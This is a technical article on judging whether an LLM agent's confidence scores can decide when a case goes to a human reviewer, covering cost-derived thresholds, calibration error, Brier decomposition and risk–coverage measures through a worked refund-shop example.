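# Measuring whether a model's confidence is fit to decide when a human takes over

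## What does a handoff gate need from a confidence score?

In selective automation, an AI system decides the cases it is likely to get right, and a person decides the rest. Researchers in pattern recognition have studied this arrangement for more than half a century under the name "classification with a reject option". It now has a new use in agents, programs in which a large language model takes actions such as sending an email or paying out money. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) write in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that the operator of such an agent must otherwise either let every output take effect, mistakes included, or have people check every output, which limits the system to the speed at which they can read.

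An online shop might use an AI agent to decide refund requests. With each decision, the system produces a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 meant to estimate how likely the decision is to be right. A gate lets the decision take effect at once if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the request to a clerk. Passing the case to a person is called a handoff, or deferral.

Coverage is the fraction of cases that the system handles without handing over. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If 1,000 requests arrive and the agent settles 600 of them, 6 wrongly, coverage is 0.60 and selective risk is 1%. In symbols, let s be the score, t the threshold, and Y a variable equal to 1 when the decision is right and 0 when it is wrong:

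- coverage = P(s ≥ t)
- selective risk = P(Y = 0 | s ≥ t)

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines selective risk more broadly as the average loss on the accepted cases, so a large wrong payment can count for more than a small one. Raising the threshold never increases coverage, and it lowers selective risk if the score is useful.

### Where scores come from

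A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. None of these numbers is the probability that the whole answer is right, so producing a confidence score always takes a further step.

One confidence score is the average log-probability of the tokens a model generates. It takes almost no extra compute, but it requires access to those probabilities and care in choosing which tokens to include. Alves and Vermeersch tested it on a model with 2 billion parameters that answered mostly reading-comprehension questions. When they averaged over only the answer, the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. When they averaged over the entire output, including its formatting and a longer explanation, this fell to 64%.

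Agreement among samples can be measured from the model's text alone. The system asks the same question several times and uses the share of matching answers as the score, which takes several times as much computing. A wrong answer still scores high if the model repeats the same misconception every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two model families. All three extra answers matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

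The system can also ask the model for a percentage. These stated scores tend to bunch on a few round values, which matters for a gate because a threshold can only separate scores that differ. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that the five most common values made up 92% of all stated confidences in its tests. That share fell to 1% when the method also used the probabilities the model gave to the digits. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch used stated only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it gives to the word "True".

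Finally, an operator can train a separate predictor on past outputs labeled right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch trained a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters on the language model's internal activations. For models whose internals are closed, they trained predictors that use only the input and output text. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses a trained predictor in content moderation to decide which of a language model's verdicts go to a human moderator.

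No source of confidence scores is best in every setting. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones 94 to 96% of the time, compared with 77 to 79% for three-sample agreement. In the experiment of Alves and Vermeersch, stated confidence scored only 57%, while the classifier on internal activations scored 88%. The small model is one likely reason for the gap, since they caution that a larger model might judge its answers better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions and finds none of them reliable enough to be the sole basis for abstaining. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated or token confidence looks better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. An operator therefore has to test the particular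 score on the particular job, starting with the threshold.

### The cost rule for a single decision

Assume for now that the clerk is always right. Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop 50 dollars and a clerk's review costs 2, and let p be the probability that the agent's decision is right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 50, while handing over costs 2 whatever p is. The agent should act when

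(1 − p) × cost of error ≤ cost of review,

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error) = 1 − 2/50 = 0.96.

At p = 0.97, acting costs 1.50 dollars on average, which is less than the 2 dollars for a review. At p = 0.95, it costs 2.50 dollars, so an agent that is right 19 times out of 20 should still hand the case over. This is because one error costs as much as 25 reviews. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two costs. If review still cost 2 dollars, the threshold would be 0.80 with errors at 10 dollars and 0.99 with errors at 200 dollars.

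The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply it to language-model agents and prove that only this threshold minimises expected cost when the score equals the true probability. They also told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let each model choose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. Neither figure followed from any cost the operator had named, which is a good reason to keep the threshold outside the model, where the operator can set it.

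The two outcomes are often hard to price. *LLM Performance Predictors* prices review by multiplying the moderators' time by their hourly rate, but the harm of an error may not be financial. Franc and colleagues discuss two formulations that avoid comparing the cost of review with the harm of an error. The shop can set the highest selective risk it will tolerate and maximize coverage, or it can set the coverage (say, because its clerks can read only 400 requests in 1,000) and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both formulations lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. The formulations differ only in where the cut-off falls and in how they treat cases exactly on it.

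All of this concerns the true probability p, but the gate has access only to the score s. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if s is too high by a constant μ, a gate set at 0.96 lets the agent act whenever p is at least 0.96 − μ. With μ = 0.04, the refund agent starts to act at p = 0.92, where each decision costs 4 dollars on average and a review costs 2.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when, among cases with confidence p, a fraction p turn out right:

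P(Y = 1 | s = p) = p, for every value p that the score takes.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₂ | Y₁ = 1, Y₂ = 0), with ties counted as one half.

An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The percentages given earlier for how often right answers ranked above wrong ones are AUROC values.

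Good calibration and good ranking don't imply each other. If the refund agent is right on 90% of requests and reports 0.90 on every one, its score is perfectly calibrated but its AUROC is 0.5. A gate at 0.96 would send every request to the clerk, and a gate at 0.90 would send none. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same constant score to show that calibration does not make a score informative. Conversely, halving every value of a good score ruins its calibration but doesn't change its ranking.

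### Cost-derived and tuned thresholds

How much each property matters depends on where the threshold came from. Suppose the shop's 1,000 requests fall into three kinds. The agent is right on 99% of 600 routine requests, 93% of 200 unusual ones and 60% of 200 disputed ones. If an error costs 50 dollars and a review costs 2, the best gate lets the agent act only on routine requests. That leaves 6 expected errors and 400 reviews, for a total of 1,100 dollars. Reviewing everything would cost 2,000 dollars, and letting the agent act on everything would cost 5,000. The table gives five scores the agent might attach to these requests. For each score, it shows the cost of a gate at the derived threshold of 0.96 and at the best threshold the shop could find by trying them all on labelled past cases.

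| Score | Routine | Unusual | Disputed | Cost at 0.96 | Cost at best tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Slightly too high on unusual requests | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| Far too low on disputed requests | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Too low throughout | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Same value for routine and unusual requests | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.60 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

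An error of 4 points on the unusual requests costs the shop 300 dollars because it moves their scores across the derived threshold of 0.96, while an error of 40 points on the disputed requests costs nothing because the clerk gets them either way. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that to follow Chow's rule, it is enough to know which side of the threshold the true probability lies on.

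*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of how much a tiny error in the score can matter at the gate's threshold. An agent is right in 75% of cases, and its score is just under 0.75 when it is right and just over 0.75 when it is wrong. Every score is very close to 0.75, which would be perfectly calibrated if the agent reported it for every case. Yet a gate set at 0.75 would let the agent act on all of its wrong decisions and send all of its correct ones to a human.

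Their remedy is a measure called cutoff calibration error. For each interval of scores, they average Y − s over all cases, counting cases outside the interval as zero, and the measure is the largest absolute value of these averages. They prove that it limits avoidable loss at every threshold t. If acting wrongly incurs a loss of t and needlessly holding back incurs a loss of 1 − t, no order-preserving adjustment of the score could reduce expected loss by more than twice the cutoff calibration error. Because this guarantee covers every threshold, the measure can overstate the problem for a gate that uses only one. In the table, the score that is far too low on disputed requests has a cutoff calibration error of 0.08, against 0.008 for the score that is slightly too high on unusual ones, although only the latter loses money at 0.96. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated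 confidence and actual success rate, is also higher for the first score.

An average over different kinds of cases can also hide problems at the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used GPT-5-mini's escalation rates to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual test conditions, it ranged from 38 percentage points too low, in loan approval, to 27 points too high, in detecting toxic comments.

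Tuning the threshold on labelled cases removes most of the need for calibration. The score that is too low throughout never reaches 0.96, so a gate with that threshold hands over every case. Once the shop moves the threshold to, say, 0.65, the same score works as well as the accurate one. The exact condition, given by Franc and colleagues, is that the score puts cases in order of their expected loss. They call such a score proper, and it can reproduce the optimal gate once the threshold is tuned to it. Tuning cannot fix the score in the last row of the table. That score is perfectly calibrated, but it gives routine and unusual requests the same value, so no threshold can separate them.

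Alves and Vermeersch found the same thing on real outputs. Scores from their classifier on internal activations differed from the observed success rate by 22 points on average and were mostly too low, while the model's stated confidence was off by only 7 points. They then chose a threshold for each score so that 95% of the accepted answers would be right. This allowed them to accept 62% of all answers using the classifier, but none using the stated confidence.

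A single threshold, even a tuned one, may not suit every kind of case. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The shop could likewise set one threshold for damaged goods and another for late deliveries, though each would need its own labelled cases.

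### Demands of a gate in use

A score always has to rank answers well, and if costs set the threshold, it must be accurate near that threshold too. A gate in daily use also needs a stable score. Meyer and colleagues kept a set of answers fixed and asked again for confidence in them, using equivalent prompts with different wording. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the decisions flipped at a threshold of 0.8. These rates are rough because they come from only 100 questions, but if they hold, the wording of a prompt would determine who handles 40 to 90 of the shop's 1,000 requests. The requests also change, for instance when the shop starts to sell furniture, and a threshold tuned on last year's requests may not suit the new ones.

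Many agents make a long series of decisions. The refund agent may look up the order, read the returns policy and check earlier claims before paying. Lin and colleagues argue that a score on the final output arrives too late for such a run, and that the next step needs an estimate available during the run. A confidence of 0.96 after the second step should mean that 96% of runs with that score at that point go on to succeed, not that the second step itself is probably correct.

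Lastly, the handoff has to improve the outcome. Chow's rule assigns every review the same fixed penalty and, in the version above, assumes the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and how much they can help also depends on when the handoff happens. Lin and colleagues contrast an agent that opens the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with one that sends an email to the wrong recipient, which may be impossible to undo. Because two runs can have the same risk of failure but differ in how much a person can still fix, they judge an intervention by how much better the expected outcome is if someone steps in than if the agent carries on. For example, a clerk who receives a doubtful refund before the payment goes out can stop it. If the same score, equally well calibrated, triggers the handoff ten minutes later, the money may already be gone.

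## What does expected calibration error measure, and what does it miss?

Published evaluations usually report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call it perhaps the most widely used measure of its kind. An evaluator sorts the test cases into bins by confidence and finds the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

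ECE = Σₖ (nₖ ÷ n) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here n is the number of test cases, nₖ is the number in bin k, accₖ is the fraction of those that the model gets right, and confₖ is its mean confidence in them. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 refund decisions that fall into three bins.

| Confidence bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Fraction right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
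| 0.7–0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.055, so stated confidence misses the success rate by 5.5 points on average. ECE does not show the direction of each miss. The signed gap, which is mean confidence (0.815) minus the overall success rate (0.78), is +0.035, and a positive value means the score is overconfident overall. It is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Direction matters for a gate because overconfidence lets errors through, while underconfidence only gives the clerk extra work.

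In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE, with ten bins, to compare ways of adjusting a classifier's probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied it to a network's confidence in its chosen answer. They found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but far more overconfident. One reason they gave for caring about calibration was that a diagnosis system should pass control to human doctors when its confidence is low.

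### Zero ECE without a usable gate

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 cases and get 800 right. Model A reports a confidence of 0.80 every time. Its single occupied bin has mean confidence 0.80 and success rate 0.80, so its ECE is 0. Model B reports 0.60 on the 800 answers that are right and 0.50 on the 200 that are wrong. With ten bins, these two values fall into separate bins, and

ECE = 0.8 × |1.00 − 0.60| + 0.2 × |0.00 − 0.50| = 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42.

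A gate at 0.55 on Model B's score accepts all 800 right answers and hands over all 200 wrong ones. Model A gives every case the same score, as in the earlier refund example, where the score was always 0.90, so a gate can only accept every case or hand over every case. Model A has the lower ECE, so an operator who chose by ECE would pick the model whose score can't be used to decide which cases to hand over.

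Naeini and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiments. One of their classifiers ranked simulated cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but had an ECE of 0.14. Their adjustment lowered the ECE to 0.00 without changing the ranking. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's (2025) finding, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, that order-preserving recalibration rarely changes the ranking a gate depends on.

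Model B's high ECE is still a valid warning to anyone who sets the threshold from costs. Like the earlier refund score that was too low throughout, Model B's confidence never reaches 0.96 and works only with a tuned threshold.

### Low ECE with errors above the threshold

Now take 10,000 cases. The system reports 0.99 on 200 of them but is right on only 90% of those. On the other 9,800 cases its score is perfectly calibrated and always below 0.98. The 200 cases add

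(200 ÷ 10,000) × |0.90 − 0.99| = 0.0018

to the ECE, and since nothing else adds to it, 0.0018 is the total. A gate at 0.98 accepts exactly those 200 cases. At a confidence of 0.99 the operator would expect 2 errors among them, and there are 20. If a review costs 2 dollars, a derived threshold of 0.98 means that an error costs 100, so the gate's errors cost 2,000 dollars. Reviewing all 200 cases would have cost 400.

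ECE averages over all cases, while selective risk concerns only the accepted ones. Among accepted cases, mean confidence can therefore exceed the success rate by as much as

ECE ÷ coverage.

An ECE of 0.0018 limits the excess to 0.3 percentage points at 60% coverage, but allows up to 9 points at the 2% coverage here. A low ECE is therefore least reassuring for a strict gate, which accepts few cases because errors are serious.

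### Errors that cancel

Binning can remove even the 0.0018 from the ECE. Suppose that 1,800 of the remaining cases have a score of 0.94 and a success rate of 95%. With ten bins, they share the top bin with the 200 overconfident cases. Mean confidence in that bin is (200 × 0.99 + 1,800 × 0.94) ÷ 2,000 = 0.945, and the success rate is (180 + 1,710) ÷ 2,000 = 0.945. The bin's gap is zero, but the gate at 0.98 still lets through 20 errors. This can happen because, as Chatterjee and Barber explain, binned ECE is the calibration error of a coarser score that gives every case the average confidence of its bin, and that score can be perfectly calibrated when the original is not.

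Pooling cases from different sources can also hide calibration errors. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* computes calibration separately for each held-out group of images, because pooling groups with different cancer rates lets overestimates and underestimates offset each other. Lin and colleagues found that pooling can conceal overconfidence that appears only late in an agent's run.

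Finer bins do not help when the cases that cancel have exactly the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom do have cancer. Within that group, everyone in one subgroup might have cancer and only 20% of another. If the subgroups are equal in size, the score is perfectly calibrated and wrong by 40 points for everybody. The term for this is grouping loss. In its squared-error form it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score:

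grouping loss = E[(q − c)²],

where q is the true probability for a case and c is the average of q over all cases with that score. In the cancer example it is 0.4² = 0.16.

Nobody observes q directly, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to find a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide cases with similar scores into regions according to their other features and compare success rates between regions, correcting for the spread that binning creates. This method misses differences within a region, so the true grouping loss may be larger. They detected grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks. The shop could run a simpler check by comparing success rates across types of request among the requests its gate accepts.

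A small grouping loss can still be expensive. In the earlier refund example, 600 routine and 200 unusual requests can share a score of 0.975, although their true success rates are 99% and 93%. Their grouping loss is only 0.0007, but the shared score costs the shop 300 dollars on these 800 requests because the true rates lie on either side of 0.96.

ECE also counts every error equally, whatever it costs. Suppose the agent reports 0.95 confidence on each of 900 small refunds and 100 large ones. It is right on 97% of the small refunds (27 errors) and 77% of the large ones (23 errors). Overall it is right on 950 of 1,000, so ECE is zero. If a wrong small refund costs 10 dollars and a wrong large one costs 500, the errors cost 11,770 dollars. If the agent had been right on 95% of each kind, ECE would still be zero, but the errors would cost 2,950 dollars.

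### Bins and sample size

The evaluator's choice of bins can change ECE a lot. With five equal-width bins instead of ten, both of Model B's scores fall in the same bin, from 0.4 to 0.6. Their mean is 0.58 and the success rate is 0.80, so the same outputs have an ECE of 0.22 instead of 0.42. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. With 15 bins, the top one runs from 0.933 to 1, so it groups scores just below a threshold of 0.96 with scores above it.

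Small test sets inflate ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score takes the values 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, with 40 test cases at each. By chance alone, the success rate in each bin typically differs from the score by 3 to 6 percentage points. ECE uses absolute gaps, so they don't cancel out, and the expected ECE is about 0.05. With 20,000 cases in total instead of 200, it would be about 0.005. Roelofs and colleagues showed this effect by drawing a million simulated test sets of 200 cases from a perfectly calibrated model whose scores imitated those of a real image classifier. The standard estimate was consistently well above the true value of zero. A difference between two ECE values can therefore be due entirely to the sizes of the test sets.

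With unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, by hiding miscalibration. Using more bins hides less but leaves fewer cases in each, so the best number of bins depends on the size of the test set. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives the number that minimises its bound on the bias.

Several estimators reduce these problems. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases reduce bias, and they proposed adding bins as long as the success rate rises from each bin to the next. For ten image classifiers, they used calibration error to choose among three recalibration methods. Standard ECE led to the same choice as a more careful reference estimate for three of the classifiers, and their estimator did so for seven. *V-ECE* (2026) fits the relation between confidence and success on one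 set of cases and measures the error on another, so noise in the fit can only lower the estimate.

Chatterjee and Barber measure calibration error without bins. They sort the cases by score, compute Y − s for each, multiply the results for each pair of neighbours, add up the products and divide the sum by the number of cases. If the score is calibrated, the products average zero. If the score is too high (or too low) throughout some region, neighbouring values of Y − s there tend to have the same sign, which makes their products positive on average. On average, this measure never exceeds the squared form of ECE, and it approaches that value as the number of cases grows.

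No estimator can be reliable for every score, though. When a score varies continuously, each value may occur only once in the test set, and a single outcome is almost no evidence of the success rate at that value. For any method of estimating squared ECE, there is a distribution of cases on which the average estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is any value inside the range of the score. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, however many cases the evaluator collects. This limit can be avoided by making smoothness assumptions or by using a score with few distinct values. Rossellini and colleagues show that ECE is testable without assumptions only if the score has few distinct values. The stated confidences of the small language model described earlier would qualify, since they take only 8 distinct values.

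### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score, an older measure from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − Yᵢ)²

A lower value is better, and the measure is proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. ECE is not proper, since Model A reached an ECE of zero by reporting the average success rate for every case. *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* attributes the difference to refinement, the part of a score's quality that calibration errors don't measure.

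In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms. If a share wₖ of the cases has score sₖ and success rate aₖ, and ā is the overall success rate, then

Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(sₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā).

The first sum is reliability, a squared version of calibration error. The second sum, which is subtracted, is resolution, which grows as the score separates cases with high success rates from cases with low ones. The last term depends only on the overall success rate (the base rate), so it is the same for any score attached to the same answers.

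| | Reliability | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Model B | 0.178 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.178 |

Model A still has the better total Brier score. Only the separate terms show that Model B has the highest resolution possible at this success rate and that its entire score comes from the reliability term. Changing Model B's 0.60 to 1 and its 0.50 to 0 would bring its score to zero, while changing Model A's constant could not bring its score below 0.160.

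Model A has the better total because of how the score weights thresholds. Rossellini and colleagues point out that proper scores are mixtures of the losses that gates incur at different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, so Model B's total includes losses at thresholds between 0.60 and 1, where its gate would hand over everything. An operator who tunes the threshold to 0.55 does not incur those losses.

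The decomposition doesn't make the 200 overconfident cases any easier to detect. They contribute 0.02 × 0.09² = 0.00016 to reliability, less than a tenth of what they add to ECE. The decomposition also doesn't isolate grouping loss. In the cancer example, the people with a score of 0.6 have a Brier score of 0.24. A model that told the subgroups apart could remove 0.16 of this, but the other 0.08 would remain even with the true probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that, for the same reason, a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might be close to the best possible or far from it.

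### Calibration measures built for decisions

As the refund example showed, miscalibration costs a gate money only when it changes a decision. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, turn this into a formula for choices between two actions. Let a(s) be the actual success rate at score s, and t the threshold derived from costs. For the refund gate, the avoidable cost per case is

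cost of error × |a(s) − t| if s and a(s) lie on opposite sides of t, and 0 otherwise.

For the refund score that was slightly too high on the 200 unusual requests, this gives 50 × 0.03 = 1.50 dollars per request, or 300 dollars in total, as before. By contrast, *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a rain forecast that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 when the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. Its ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above loses nothing, because correcting the forecast would not change what they do.

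The formula requires a known threshold, but the developer of a model that many operators will use does not know their thresholds. Several measures give guarantees that hold for every threshold. The table shows four of them for the earlier examples, with the 200 overconfident cases in their own bin. Losses use the earlier scale, where the loss is t for acting wrongly and 1 − t for holding back needlessly.

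| Measure | Model B | 200 overconfident cases in 10,000 | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.42 | 0.0018 | At any threshold, avoidable loss per case is at most this value |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.50 | 0.09 | If the threshold is a bin edge, mean confidence among accepted cases is off by at most this value |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.32 | 0.0018 | At any threshold, no order-preserving adjustment of the score saves more than twice this value |
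| Calibration decision loss | 0.18 to 0.84 | at most 0.0036 | In any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, recalibration gains at most this value |

All of these measures compare a gate with the best use of the same score. Model A would get zero on every row, because recalibration cannot improve it.

Maximum calibration error, also from Naeini and colleagues, is the largest gap in any bin. It is the only measure in the table that clearly flags the 200 cases, because it doesn't average them with the other 9,800. But it depends heavily on the bins with the fewest answers. If a bin contains only one answer, a wrong one given with a confidence of 0.99, the maximum error is at least 0.99 regardless of the rest of the data.

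The guarantee for ECE, like the one for cutoff calibration error described earlier, comes from Rossellini and colleagues. Both guarantees limit the average avoidable loss over all cases. In the example, an error costs 100 dollars, so an ECE of 0.0018 limits the avoidable loss to 0.18 dollars per case, or 1,800 dollars over 10,000 cases. This is close to the gate's actual avoidable loss of 1,600 dollars. The cutoff calibration error limits the loss to 3,600 dollars.

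An evaluator can estimate cutoff calibration error for any score, but the proven accuracy is modest. With 10,000 cases, the published bound guarantees with 95% certainty only that the estimate is within 0.22 of the true value, though real estimates may be much closer. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that the measure considers only order-preserving adjustments and so misses other kinds of miscalibration. Rossellini and colleagues regard this restriction as common sense, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Their argument is persuasive for a gate with one threshold, unless the answers with the highest confidence turn out to be less reliable than those just below them.

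Hu and Wu propose calibration decision loss, which also covers decisions with more than two options, such as paying a refund, asking for a photograph or calling a clerk. They prove that it lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE, which gives the ranges in the table. However, it is hard to estimate from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues consider perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, for which the true loss is zero. Because no two scores are the same, an evaluator could assign each score the action that suited its outcome in hindsight. The loss computed from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample.

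Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measure how closely a gate meets its target error rate. They tune a threshold on labelled cases to reach the target, record the error rate on new cases, and average the absolute difference between the two rates over targets from 5% to 30%. They prefer this target calibration error to ECE because a gate must control risk at specific operating points. In one test on biomedical questions, gates that relied on the spread of a model's possible answers missed strict targets by a wide margin. The measure penalises a gate even for making fewer errors than its target allows, so an operator who cares mainly about safety should also check whether the error rate was above or below the target.

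### Remaining uses of ECE

ECE remains useful when people read the confidence score directly or when many operators derive thresholds from different costs. It can also track one system over time if the bins and the number of test cases stay fixed. Bairaktari and colleagues show that if an operator rounds each score down to the lower edge of its bin before acting on it, the avoidable loss is at most twice the binned ECE.

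The rounding makes this less useful for strict gates. The best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, which suggests about ten bins for 1,000 cases. With ten bins, a score of 0.99 rounds down to 0.9, so a gate at 0.96 would hand every case with a score below 1 to a human.

An operator with one gate and a known threshold can compute the signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, for only the accepted cases. For the 200 overconfident cases, the gap is 0.99 − 0.90 = +0.09, which reveals a problem that was not apparent from the ECE of 0.0018. For Model B at a threshold of 0.55, it is 0.60 − 1.00 = −0.40, so the accepted answers are much more reliable than their scores indicate.

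## What do risk–coverage measures show?

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as a gate's threshold varies across its full range. The curve depends only on how the score ranks the cases, not on the score's values.

Suppose an agent has decided five refund requests. Ranked from most to least confident, its decisions are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. A gate can accept only the first decision, or the first two, and so on.

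| Decisions accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Errors ÷ all five cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the mean of the selective risks, and lower is better:

AURC = (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 5 = 0.197.

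The last column divides the errors by all the cases instead of the accepted ones. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this the generalised risk. It is the probability that an incoming case is one the agent gets wrong and the gate lets through. Its mean is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC):

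AUGRC = (0 + 0 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 2/5) ÷ 5 = 0.16.

If the first error moves to the top of the list, the order becomes wrong, right, right, right, wrong. The agent still makes two errors in five, but AURC rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 5 = 0.497, about two and a half times its earlier value. AUGRC rises by half, to 0.24.

Even a perfect ranking, with every right decision above every wrong one, has an AURC above zero, because at high coverage the gate must accept some errors. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, therefore subtract the AURC of the perfect ranking and call the remainder excess AURC. For a large test set with overall error rate r, the amount to subtract is approximately

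r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

For the five refunds it is exactly 0.13. The table compares several orders of the same five decisions.

| Order | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 1.00 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Original order | 0.83 | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.16 |
| First error moved to the top | 0.50 | 0.497 | 0.367 | 0.24 |
| Average over random orders | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0.24 |

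With the error at the top, AUROC and AUGRC are the same as for a random order, but AURC is worse because that error raises the selective risk at every coverage.

An AURC can change with how the evaluator orders cases that have the same score and with the range of coverage. Ties matter for stated confidences, which take so few values. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the average over all random orders within each tied group. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result published without its coverage range. The earlier publication reported an AURC of 0.068 for a perfect ranking of 300 problems, but other figures suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, which would have given about 0.01.

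### Differences in accuracy and cost

AUROC compares right outputs with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. That is fine for comparing two confidence scores on the same outputs, but it can mislead when the outputs differ. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019), Ding, Liu and colleagues took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 images and changed its 300 least confident right answers into wrong ones. The altered classifier was no better at any threshold and worse at many. Yet its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981, because the new errors all had low scores and were easy to tell from the remaining right answers. AURC correctly got worse, from 0.0044 to 0.0061.

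Excess AURC has the same weakness as AUROC here. With the formula above, it falls from 0.0033 to 0.0030, which looks like an improvement. AUGRC, like AURC, gets worse. For a large test set, Traub and colleagues show that

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² ÷ 2,

where a is the agent's accuracy. Ding and colleagues' figures give an AUGRC of 0.0039 before the change and 0.0043 after it. The formula also shows that when accuracy is fixed, AUGRC ranks scores exactly as AUROC does.

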